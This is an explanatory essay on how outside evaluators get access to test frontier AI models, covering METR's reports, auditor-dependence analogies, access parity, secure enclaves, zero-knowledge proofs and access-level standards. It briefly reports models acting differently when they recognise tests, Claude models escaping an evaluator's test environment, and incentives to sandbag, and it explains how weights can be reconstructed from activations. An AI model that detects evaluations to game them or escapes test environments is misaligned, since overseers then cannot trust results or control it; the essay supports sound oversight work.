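A developer that can choose which model version is evaluated has more chances to pass. Suppose five checkpoints have the same flaw, and each has a 30% chance of passing a noisy test. A developer that tests one at random has a 30% chance of a clean result. If it can test all five and publish the best result, its chance is $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 83%, assuming the results are independent. The same arithmetic applies to a company that tries five evaluators and keeps the most lenient. METR reduced this problem in its Frontier Risk Report by asking each company for its most capable internal model, whether or not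 the company planned to release it.

METR's own terms were weakest on publication. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the Frontier Risk Report, but METR let companies withdraw silently, so another could have started and left without readers knowing. The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. Some details that supported its main claims were redacted without a note.

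If a developer blocks a report without disclosing it, readers also lose the evidence that a visible withdrawal would give them. Suppose evaluators test 100 models, ten of which have a flaw, and identify six of the ten. If developers block five of those six reports, the public sees 95 reports, only one of which describes a flaw. Readers who knew that 100 evaluations had begun could ask about the missing five, but others would conclude that flaws are rare.

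METR acknowledges that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability. It also points out that some earlier agreements required it to submit reports for approval, whereas this time the companies saw a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy. The option to leave silently may also have persuaded cautious companies to join. METR could reasonably have preferred a report on four companies under these terms to no report at all, but a company that isn't in the report may have joined the pilot and then left.

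### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Other industries have much longer experience with inspectors chosen by the companies they inspect. The best experiment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where since 1996 highly polluting factories have had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compared the auditors' readings with repeat measurements at the same places, usually taken within a couple of weeks.

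Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed 59% over the limit. The auditors therefore reported at most 7 of every 59 violations, or 12%. At least 56% of the factories they passed were over the limit, compared with 59% of all factories, so the regulator could learn almost nothing from a clean report. Auditors also put 73% of their particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, although only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. A reading just under the limit presumably attracts less attention than a very low one.

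This happened even though the state recertified auditors every two years, could disqualify them for false reports, and barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. Factories could still choose among auditors, and those known for leniency got more work. The average price of an audit was about 24,000 rupees, well below the roughly 40,000 that Duflo and colleagues estimated a proper audit of a typical textile plant would cost, so some auditors probably didn't take all the readings.

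The researchers changed the arrangement for about half of 473 factories:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the work.
- An independent team repeated 20% of the readings without warning the factory.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. The same audit firms reported higher pollution at factories in the new scheme than at factories that had hired them directly, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with better ones. The factories then reduced their emissions, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

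Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They think the changes depended on each other. With repeat measurements alone, auditors would still want to seem lenient so that factories would rehire them, and with a fixed fee alone, they could still take bribes. Some false reporting continued under the new scheme. Auditors put 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

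AI developers, like factories in the ordinary system, usually choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back. The comparison is weaker on payment, because METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. The Gujarat study also gives no reason to think that AI evaluators invent their findings. Gujarat's auditors could have measured the pollution and often reported something else, whereas an AI evaluator may honestly report everything she found and still miss the flaw because the developer withheld the evidence.

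Gujarat's solution would also be hard to copy. Dozens of firms were available there for random assignment, but only a few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and they specialise in different risks. A second team could check a chimney reading with standard equipment, but to repeat an AI evaluation it would need the same access from the developer, and the two teams might still disagree about what counts as scheming in a transcript. Gujarat's regulator could also act on bad readings, and about a tenth of the factories in the study had had their utilities cut off at least once in the previous year. An AI company that receives a bad report on a voluntary evaluation may face only embarrassment.

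### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's cars passed their tests because the tests were easy to recognise. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in certain diesel cars detected when the car was being tested for emissions and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard.

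Volkswagen's software could detect an emissions test from simple signals. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the government's violation notice, which lists the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure. These signals closely followed the official test procedure. For example, a car on rollers in a laboratory doesn't need steering. The regulator could have repeated the same test many times and got a clean result each time.

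Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, raised the alarm in 2014 by analysing emissions from Volkswagen cars in ordinary use, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. They did not need the company's records or its permission to drive a car. After the scandal, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests to look for devices that cheat emissions tests, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015).

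Language models can also behave differently when something in their context suggests a test, and the Volkswagen case shows that such behaviour can fool a regulator for years (the cars dated from the 2009 to 2015 model years). People at Volkswagen installed the software, but an AI model could learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so its developer might be as mistaken as the evaluator. Giving someone enough access to notice the behaviour then matters more than catching the developer in a lie.

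The analogy also fails in a way that should worry AI evaluators more, because anyone can buy a car and measure its exhaust emissions, but outsiders have only partial access to AI models. They can test a released model, but they can't observe how it behaves with millions of other customers, or test a model that a company uses only internally. The nearest equivalent of a road test is the record of real use, which the developer holds. Even METR's team at Anthropic doesn't get customer data.

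### Innocent refusals and careful readers

A developer might refuse access for reasons unrelated to a flaw, such as protecting a trade secret, protecting its customers' privacy, or fearing that deep access would help someone steal the model. If developers with a flaw refuse 60% of the time and developers without one refuse 50% of the time, a refusal raises the probability of a flaw only from 10% to about 12%. If the two rates are equal, a refusal doesn't change the probability.

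Nobody has measured these rates, so readers have to judge from the circumstances. If a company set one rule for all its models before it trained this one, it can't have based the rule on what it found in this one. It would be more suspicious if the company had given an evaluator certain records for its last three models and withheld them for the fourth. It also matters whether the company offered a substitute, such as letting the evaluator read the records on the company's premises.

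Even if a refusal tells the reader nothing about the model, she still has only the weaker test. A clean result on that test leaves a 7.2% chance of a flaw, instead of the 1.1% that the stronger test would leave.

A second objection is that competent readers can allow for weak access. If a report states that the evaluator could only send prompts, readers can treat a clean result as weak evidence, and the developer gains little by limiting access. This is partly right, and it's a good reason to publish the terms of every evaluation. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to help readers make this adjustment. At the first level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the methods for the top two levels don't exist yet.

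To make the adjustment, the reader still needs some idea of the detection power, and the few existing measurements range widely even for planted flaws. She also needs to know what the developer left out, and a silent exit or an unmentioned redaction hides this. Knowing that a test was weak keeps her from being too confident, but it doesn't give her the evidence a stronger test would have produced. A government deciding whether to allow a dangerous model may need that evidence.

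Many people will also never read the terms. A developer can quote "independent evaluators found no evidence of sabotage" in an announcement without describing what access they had.

### When access makes evaluators dependent

Evaluators with more access, such as a desk inside the company, have more to lose if the company stops inviting them. This complicates the obvious remedy for weak access, which is to give evaluators more. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and AI companies. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

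METR is unusually frank that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the Frontier Risk Report and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions. Each decision looks justifiable on its own, but readers can't see their combined effect.

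After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research similarly edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments, The Indian Express reports. They said that, apart from these edits, OpenAI's involvement removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this worry affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

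Critics see closer ties than these. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces overlaps in staff and funding across the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations. The field is small, and the people who understand the models best have often worked with those who built them. These ties could make an evaluator more lenient, but they don't show that any particular finding is wrong.

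In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum asks that no frontier AI company own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or offer rewards that depend on its findings. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) looks for gaps in the forum's longer rules, AEF-1. Under these rules, evaluators must say whether their evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company under evaluation or its direct competitors, which misses people who have just left the company or hope to join it. According to Bak-Coleman, one evaluator in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR could still correctly answer "No". By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

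Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Full operational independence is hard to achieve when they use Anthropic's computers, offices and internal tools.

Dependence can be weighed against the benefit of access. Let $s$ be the probability that an evaluator who finds a flaw reports it clearly enough for readers to notice. The public then learns of an existing flaw with probability $d \times s$. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that deeper access raises $d$ from 30% to 90%, but the closer relationship lowers $s$ from 100% to 60%. The product rises from 30% to 54%, so the public is still better off, and a clean report leaves about a 5% chance of a flaw. Deeper access would leave the public worse off only if $s$ fell below one third.

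METR's admissions suggest a much smaller loss than that, since they mostly concern tone, comparisons and weak claims. Gujarat's auditors show that $s$ can fall very low when the inspected party chooses and pays the auditor. A right to publish without approval, such as METR now has at Anthropic, protects $s$ for the current report but doesn't guarantee access for the next one.

### Access parity

One way to limit the developer's choice is to tie outsiders' access to what its own staff used. Apollo Research and AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, proposed this "access parity" in May 2026. Under their proposal, if a company's internal evaluations relied on a certain kind of access, its outside evaluators should get the functional equivalent, unless the company can show that they don't need it or that an alternative would work as well. For example, Anthropic suppressed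 patterns in Mythos Preview's activations that were associated with testing, so by that standard outsiders evaluating the model should have been able to do the same.

The principle is attractive because it makes the developer justify withholding something, whereas now the evaluator has to justify asking for it. A company that needed a method for its own safety tests will also struggle to argue that the method is useless to anyone else.

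However, parity achieves little if the developer's internal evaluation is poor. If the developer's own staff only send prompts and would find a flaw 30% of the time, outsiders with the same access will do no better unless they are more skilled. A clean result from them would still leave about a 7.2% chance of a flaw. Parity alone could even reward a company for testing less, because it would then have to give outsiders less access. A company could also keep its internal methods secret, so that outsiders would not know what access to ask for.

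Apollo Research and AVERI therefore combine parity with a minimum level of access that doesn't depend on what the company did. This minimum includes the raw reasoning trace, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, relevant tools and intermediate activations. Rules for internal evaluations would help too. The EU's Code of Practice counts activations, gradients and logits, where appropriate, as part of adequate access for a developer's in-house evaluators. If outsiders had parity with that standard, they would get much more access than they usually do now.

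The proposal lets a company withhold access that it can show is unnecessary, but doesn't name anyone to judge whether the company has shown this, so the exception could become a large loophole. Outsiders may also have less time with the same tools. An employee may have had months to learn an interpretability tool that an outsider can use for less than a week.

Parity also leaves the developer free to choose the evaluator, the month of the evaluation and whether to invite the same people again. To address some of this, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms to stop companies shopping for lenient auditors, cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. In Gujarat, auditors passed most of the factories that broke the limit even though the state already had certification, rotation and the threat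 of disqualification, so safeguards like these may not be enough while companies choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

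## Can deep access be given without leaking the model?

A developer may refuse deep access because it fears the model will leak. A model is a file of weights, and anyone who copies the file can run it, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can't take it back.

### What a developer could lose

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the cost of training the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars, and the biggest models of 2026 presumably cost a good deal more. A thief doesn't always need the file itself. At many points in a model, the software multiplies a list of incoming activations $a$ by a matrix of weights $W$ to get a list of outgoing activations $y$:

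$$y = Wa$$

If $a$ has 8,000 entries, each row of $W$ holds 8,000 unknown weights, and each pair of $a$ and $y$ gives one equation per row. Someone who can read both lists for about 8,000 sufficiently different tokens can solve for the whole matrix. Casper and colleagues think that sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to do much harm, but that some combinations of weights and activations could let an auditor reconstruct the rest.

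Log-probabilities reveal less, but they can still expose details of the model's architecture. A model computes all its logits from one final list of activations, and developers often keep the length of that list secret. If it has 8,000 entries and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, every set of 100,000 logits is a mixture of the same 8,000 patterns. An evaluator who collects 10,000 sets can count the patterns with ordinary linear algebra. Using log-probabilities instead of logits adds at most one to the count. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Carlini and colleagues on such attacks. An interface that returns only the few most likely tokens makes these attacks harder.

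Rivals would value such details. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that learned a year's worth of improvements could match a model's performance using about 35% of the computation.

Deep access also creates risks for the public. An evaluator who studies a developer's safety filters learns how to get past them, and an attacker who stole her notes could use what she learned. Charnock and colleagues add that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Even an honest evaluator can be careless. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, list threats ranging from a password left in an unsecured code repository to espionage by a government.

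Guarding against leaks takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer may have few people with the right experience, and that they may be busy. Longer evaluations also need more supervision and can delay a release.

These objections are serious, and strongest for the weights, because a leak is permanent. Bucknall and colleagues think a good contract could plausibly deal with the risk of sharing log-probabilities. Casper and colleagues point out that developers already trust their employees with these secrets and try to hire each other's researchers, so an employee may be more likely than an auditor to carry knowledge to a competitor.

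### Running the evaluator's code on the developer's servers

Structured access can give an evaluator de facto white-box access. Her code runs on the developer's servers, and only the results come back to her. For example, she might submit code that trains a probe on 500 prompts and returns the probe's scores. Tlaie and Farrell list NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric among existing projects for examining large models remotely. Casper and colleagues describe a variant in which the evaluator gets complete access to a mock model and mock data, writes and debugs her tests there, and then submits them to run on the real model.

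The evaluator has to trust that the server ran her code on the right model and returned the true results. She can include checks, such as a probe trained on random labels, which should do no better than guessing. That would catch some made-up results, but not a developer that ran her code correctly on a different model.

The developer can limit how much data leaves. If the weights take up one terabyte and the interface returns at most 100 megabytes a day, copying them out would take about 27 years. But a limit on volume doesn't protect an architectural secret that fits in one sentence. It also doesn't stop someone from working out a small part of the weights, so the developer may prefer to return only a probe's score, without the activations behind it. This makes exploratory work harder, because the evaluator has to know what she is looking for before she asks.

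Casper and colleagues think that how to design a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface is an open research problem. They also want a process that lets a developer object to a particular request and have someone rule on the objection.

### Working on the developer's premises

An evaluator who works on site can use the developer's own tools without waiting for someone to build an interface. Casper and colleagues expect this to be more flexible and efficient than remote access. They compare it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose 300 or more inspectors visit nuclear facilities.

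On site, an evaluator with suitable permissions can read the code that loads the model, watch a test run, and ask an engineer about a strange result. She still depends on the developer's computers to show her the right files. The developer also has to trust her discretion, because she will remember what she saw even if she leaves her laptop behind. Contracts, training in handling secrets and penalties for leaks help, as they do in financial auditing. Tlaie and Farrell add that such rules shouldn't weaken protection for whistleblowers.

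In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible", partly because governments may regard foreign inspectors as spies. Evaluators such as METR have since worked on site at developers by agreement, so the objection no longer holds for voluntary visits, though it still applies to compulsory inspections across borders.

### Secure enclaves

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's operator can't look into. In the recent hardware described in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the processor encrypts the memory with keys that the host system never holds. It also detects tampering and produces an attestation, a signed report that identifies the software inside the enclave.

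For an evaluation, the developer and the evaluator would first agree on a program and check the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running it. The developer would then send in the encrypted weights, the evaluator would send in encrypted questions, and only the scores would come out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says this setup would protect the developer's secrets and stop the developer from gaming the test.

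Running a model inside an enclave slows it only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter one. Models too large for a single GPU used to be a bigger obstacle. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) named the lack of multi-GPU support as the central limitation, with NVIDIA's H100 chip as its main example. The Blackwell paper, from August, describes a system that also encrypts the traffic between GPUs. That should be enough for many large models to answer questions inside an enclave, though training runs use hundreds or thousands of chips.

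Companies are already using or studying the technology for other purposes. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a Microsoft Azure service publishes a policy specifying the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents research on protecting the company's model weights and its users' data.

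Evaluations have made less progress. Bucknall and colleagues describe an early demonstration by Trask and colleagues that could only run benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone involved had to be online at the same time.

An enclave lets the evaluator verify which program produced her scores without trusting the developer's word. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), she has to trust the chipmaker's root keys and firmware instead, along with the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing. *FlashProve-Next* also notes that the protection is tied to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. An attestation only identifies the program, so someone still has to read the code to check that it does what both sides think it does.

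### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular reply without revealing the model's weights. The developer publishes a commitment, a short value that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It then attaches a proof to each reply, and anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the reply can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

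Until recently, this was far too slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Even in September 2026, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reported that a proof for GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, took 526 seconds for 16 tokens on ordinary processors.

Three systems from November 2026 do much better, though in different ways. Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system from the company MoonMath.ai. FlashProve-Next is Song's own work and, despite its name, doesn't come from Anthropic. The last two are single-author preprints.

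| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion parameters |
| Proving time on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 450 seconds for one proof |
| Cost compared with running the model | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times | – |
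| Size of one proof | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | About 8 MB |
| Time to check one proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core | – |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Intended, but not yet proved for this version |

FlashProve is much faster than an earlier system, VerInf. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to an Anthropic figure reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve would take about nine seconds, though the two may have used different hardware.

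Sable is cheap, at about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, but each proof reveals some information about the computation. Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Sable is therefore better suited to checking whether a company is running the open-weight model it advertises.

The evaluator no longer has to trust the developer or a chipmaker, but she must trust the cryptography and the software that checks the proofs. According to Help Net Security, FlashProve's builders don't promise that their paper, formally verified protocol and running code all match.

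The FlashProve and Sable proofs also cover only replies from a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic throughout. Companies normally serve models with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version ranks a different token first from the usual model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts. If these differences were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than one time in 1,000. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version's top-ranked token at every position. An honest developer would therefore have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser check.

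FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, while some transcripts from the Hugging Face attack were millions of tokens long. FlashProve doesn't hide the architecture, and Infobae adds that the time taken to produce a proof might leak information about the weights.

FlashProve-Next avoids the whole-number version by checking a random sample of the original computation and allowing for rounding. But at its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering the share that can go undetected to 10% would make proving take about 6.6 times as much computing work.

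*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that gives up more certainty for speed. It records a 7-billion-parameter model's computation in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals a small part of it for checking. An older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a full inference by the same model. However, the faster method discloses some activations and weights with each check.

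Evaluators can also save time by checking only a sample of replies. Suppose a developer has given 10,000 replies and used the wrong model for 1% of them. Checking a FlashProve proof for every reply would take about 47 hours. Checking 300 at random would take 85 minutes and have a 95% chance of including at least one reply from the wrong model, as long as the developer couldn't change its replies after learning which ones the evaluator had picked.

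### Keeping the test secret from the developer

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the hacking problems in a private test. If the developer sees the questions and trains the model to refuse them and close variants, the score might fall to 5% while the model's ability on other problems stays the same. The questions could also enter the training data by accident and make a later model look more capable than it is. Some tests contain information that would be dangerous if it leaked.

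Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem. Let $P_D$ and $P_E$ be what the developer and the evaluator want to keep private, and $R_D$ and $R_E$ what each needs from the other. The problem arises when both of these overlaps contain something:

$$P_D \cap R_E \neq \varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad P_E \cap R_D \neq \varnothing$$

The developer may not need to see the evaluator's questions, but it has reason to monitor her to make sure she stays within the agreed limits, and that monitoring may reveal the questions. The reason for monitoring became stronger after the incidents of July 2026, in which Claude models got out of an outside evaluator's test environment.

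Current practice mostly protects the developer. When evaluators use a developer's servers, they usually have to trust that it isn't recording their prompts. This is why ARC-AGI's creators tested OpenAI's o3 on only a "semi-private" set of their visual puzzles and withheld the fully private set. Structured access can make the problem worse, since one version requires the developer to read and approve all the evaluator's code. Bucknall and colleagues found that two proposals for zero-knowledge audits also assumed the developer could see the whole test.

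Of the four remedies, enclaves come closest to protecting both sides, because neither side has to see what the other puts in. A neutral intermediary who sees everything could provide the same protection with less technology, but both sides would have to agree on someone they trust.

Keeping the test secret from the developer can also make it less effective. Anthropic said that if it had known more about how METR, then called ARC, was testing one of its models, it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour. Bucknall and colleagues would rather tell evaluators more about the model than tell the developer more about the test. An evaluator could also explain her general method and show the developer some questions while holding others back. If the model did much better or worse on the questions the developer had seen, she would know not to trust that score. She could use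 each held-back set only once, because running it on the developer's servers might expose it.

### Is the tested model the deployed one?

Even a well-run evaluation can test a different model from the one the developer releases. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer might have a commercial reason to submit one version for evaluation and sell another. The mismatch can also be unintentional, because a model may change considerably during a 20-day evaluation before release.

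Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each model version an arbitrary ID, which would let evaluators and customers check whether they have the same version without learning anything else about the model. This would prevent accidental mix-ups, but a dishonest developer could give two different models the same ID.

A cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file, is harder to fake. Changing even one weight almost certainly changes the string. If the developer publishes the hash before the evaluation, it can't later pass off a different file as the one the evaluator tested. But the hash doesn't show which file a server used to answer a customer, so the evaluator also needs an enclave's attestation or a proof for each reply. A hash is also too strict for some purposes, because compressing the weights to save money changes it completely even if the model behaves almost the same.

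The weights are also only part of the product. A new system prompt or a weaker safety filter can change what customers get without changing the hash of the weights. Microsoft's policy for its enclaves covers the system prompt, and FlashProve-Next commits the developer to its hidden prompts and its rule for choosing tokens.

Statistical tests need less cooperation. The evaluator saves replies from the model she tested, sends the same prompts to the public product, and compares the two sets. Suppose the tested model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time and a substitute does so 50% of the time. With about 400 replies from each, she has roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

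Now suppose the developer uses the substitute for only a share $s$ of requests. If $p$ and $q$ are the two models' rates of answering "yes", the public product's rate is

$$(1-s)\,p + s\,q$$

This differs from $p$ by only $s(p-q)$, and the number of replies she needs is roughly proportional to $1/s^2$. When $s$ is 10%, she needs about 38,000 replies from each. Song likewise describes substitution at low rates as undetectable from the visible text alone.

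More sensitive tests compare activations or rerun the request with the same random choices. Song notes that these tests work when the checker has the weights, the full prompt and the random seed, which customers of a closed model never have. An evaluator working inside the developer might have them.

Even a clear difference in outputs may have an innocent explanation, such as a new system prompt. Finding no difference isn't conclusive either, because a developer that recognises the evaluator's account could send her requests to the approved model and everyone else's to the substitute. She can make this harder by buying access as an ordinary customer, unless the developer uses the model only internally.

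## How should an evaluation's access be recorded?

Readers can account for an evaluation's limits only if someone has recorded them. Several groups have proposed ways to do so. Some proposals describe what evaluators could access, some rate how much confidence their conclusions deserve, and others list what evaluators should publish about their tests.

### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, each of which includes everything in the level below it.

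| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, several checkpoints, a helpful-only version, raw reasoning traces, safety filters on or off | System prompt and tools, topics in the training data, the developer's assertions about its own tests, how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the software draws tokens, log-probabilities, the safety filters' responses | Adds tool configurations, sampling settings, how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
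| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning towards an objective the evaluator chooses, direct access to the safety filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, rules for staff access | More than 20 business days |

They match the levels to three possible meanings of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice, with AL1 as the minimum. They think developers could offer AL2 now without much extra security risk. In January 2026, they believed no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

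Real evaluations don't fit the levels well. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they fell short of AL1 whatever else Anthropic gave them. Apollo's four-month pilot inside OpenAI is much longer than AL3 requires, and it covers records of training interventions, which aren't part of any level. But OpenAI's announced list of what Apollo will get doesn't include activations or gradients, so the pilot may not reach AL3.

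A single level can also hide differences in access. Suppose two evaluators each have six weeks. One has white-box tools but only minimal information about the model, and the other has all the developer's documents but can only send prompts. If an evaluation has to meet every part of a level to claim it, both are at AL1. Yet only the first could fine-tune the model to bring out a hidden ability, and only the second could read the developer's test reports and find a result that contradicts the published ones. The label doesn't distinguish them from an evaluator who could do neither.

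Averaging would be worse, because it would let good documents make up for missing access to activations. Charnock and colleagues write that the aspects of access do not appear to substitute for one another. For example, they say that a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour) can be very hard to find by prompting, even for someone who has the whole training dataset. They also accept that a company may offer different levels of model access, information and time, so reporting three levels instead of one would be in the spirit of their proposal.

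Even three levels would leave gaps. The information in AL3 includes dataset contents and transcripts of the developer's internal tests, but not the model's attempts at training tasks or their scores. An evaluator could truthfully claim AL3 and still be unable to check whether training rewarded deception.

Apollo Research's evaluation of GPT-5.5 shows how much access to one channel can matter. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the model had a reason to underperform, because it understood that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove the ability or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly, but its reasoning traces had moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with none in the control condition. An evaluator without the traces would have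 reported only the high scores, which look reassuring on their own.

### Standards for evaluators, auditors and developers

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, evaluators need "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Unlike the three levels, this ties access to the question under study. The standard recommends sharing system prompts, information about training, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities where relevant. It also recommends fine-tuning access if the model's users can fine-tune it.

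But AEF-1 doesn't specify which methods a question requires. The evaluator and the developer have to agree on what is sufficient, and a reader who learns only that an evaluation followed AEF-1 won't know what they agreed. Evaluators can add their own rules. SecureBio, for example, follows an expanded version of the standard in all its model assessments.

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, which rate confidence instead of access. They recommend the first level as a baseline for advanced AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess the company as a whole. From the rating, a reader can tell roughly how far the auditors had to trust the company, but not which evidence they had to take on trust. Two audits could get the same rating even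 if the auditors took the training records on trust in one and the monitoring records in the other.

Other standards cover what a published report should contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets one for developers' model reports, starting with tests of chemical and biological risks. This helps readers judge how well the developer ran a test, but a developer evaluating its own model has no access dispute to report. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada asks evaluators to describe the context of their measurements well enough for readers to judge how far the results generalise.

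OpenAI's playbook has the most detailed advice on test conditions. It recommends that evaluators state the claim they are testing, the exact system, the budget, how they tried to get the model's best performance, and how they checked that the result was valid. The system includes the harness, the software that lets a model act as an agent by giving it tools, tracking its work and retrying failed steps.

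The token budget can change a result considerably. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the limit in its hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. Someone who saw only the 10-million-token score could easily have mistaken it for the model's maximum. OpenAI therefore wants evaluators to call such a score a lower bound.

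OpenAI's list has no entry for access that the evaluator requested but didn't get, or for what the developer removed from the report. The playbook also doesn't settle how to evaluate misalignment, where those omissions would matter most. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on a survey of 28 earlier works, covers more. It lists six kinds of context to report: who the auditors are, what the evaluation covers, what methods they used, what resources they could access, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed it.

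### Saying what is missing

METR has often told readers about redactions even when it couldn't publish the redacted material. A useful note about redactions covers what the developer removed, whether its reasons were good, and whether the removal affects the conclusions.

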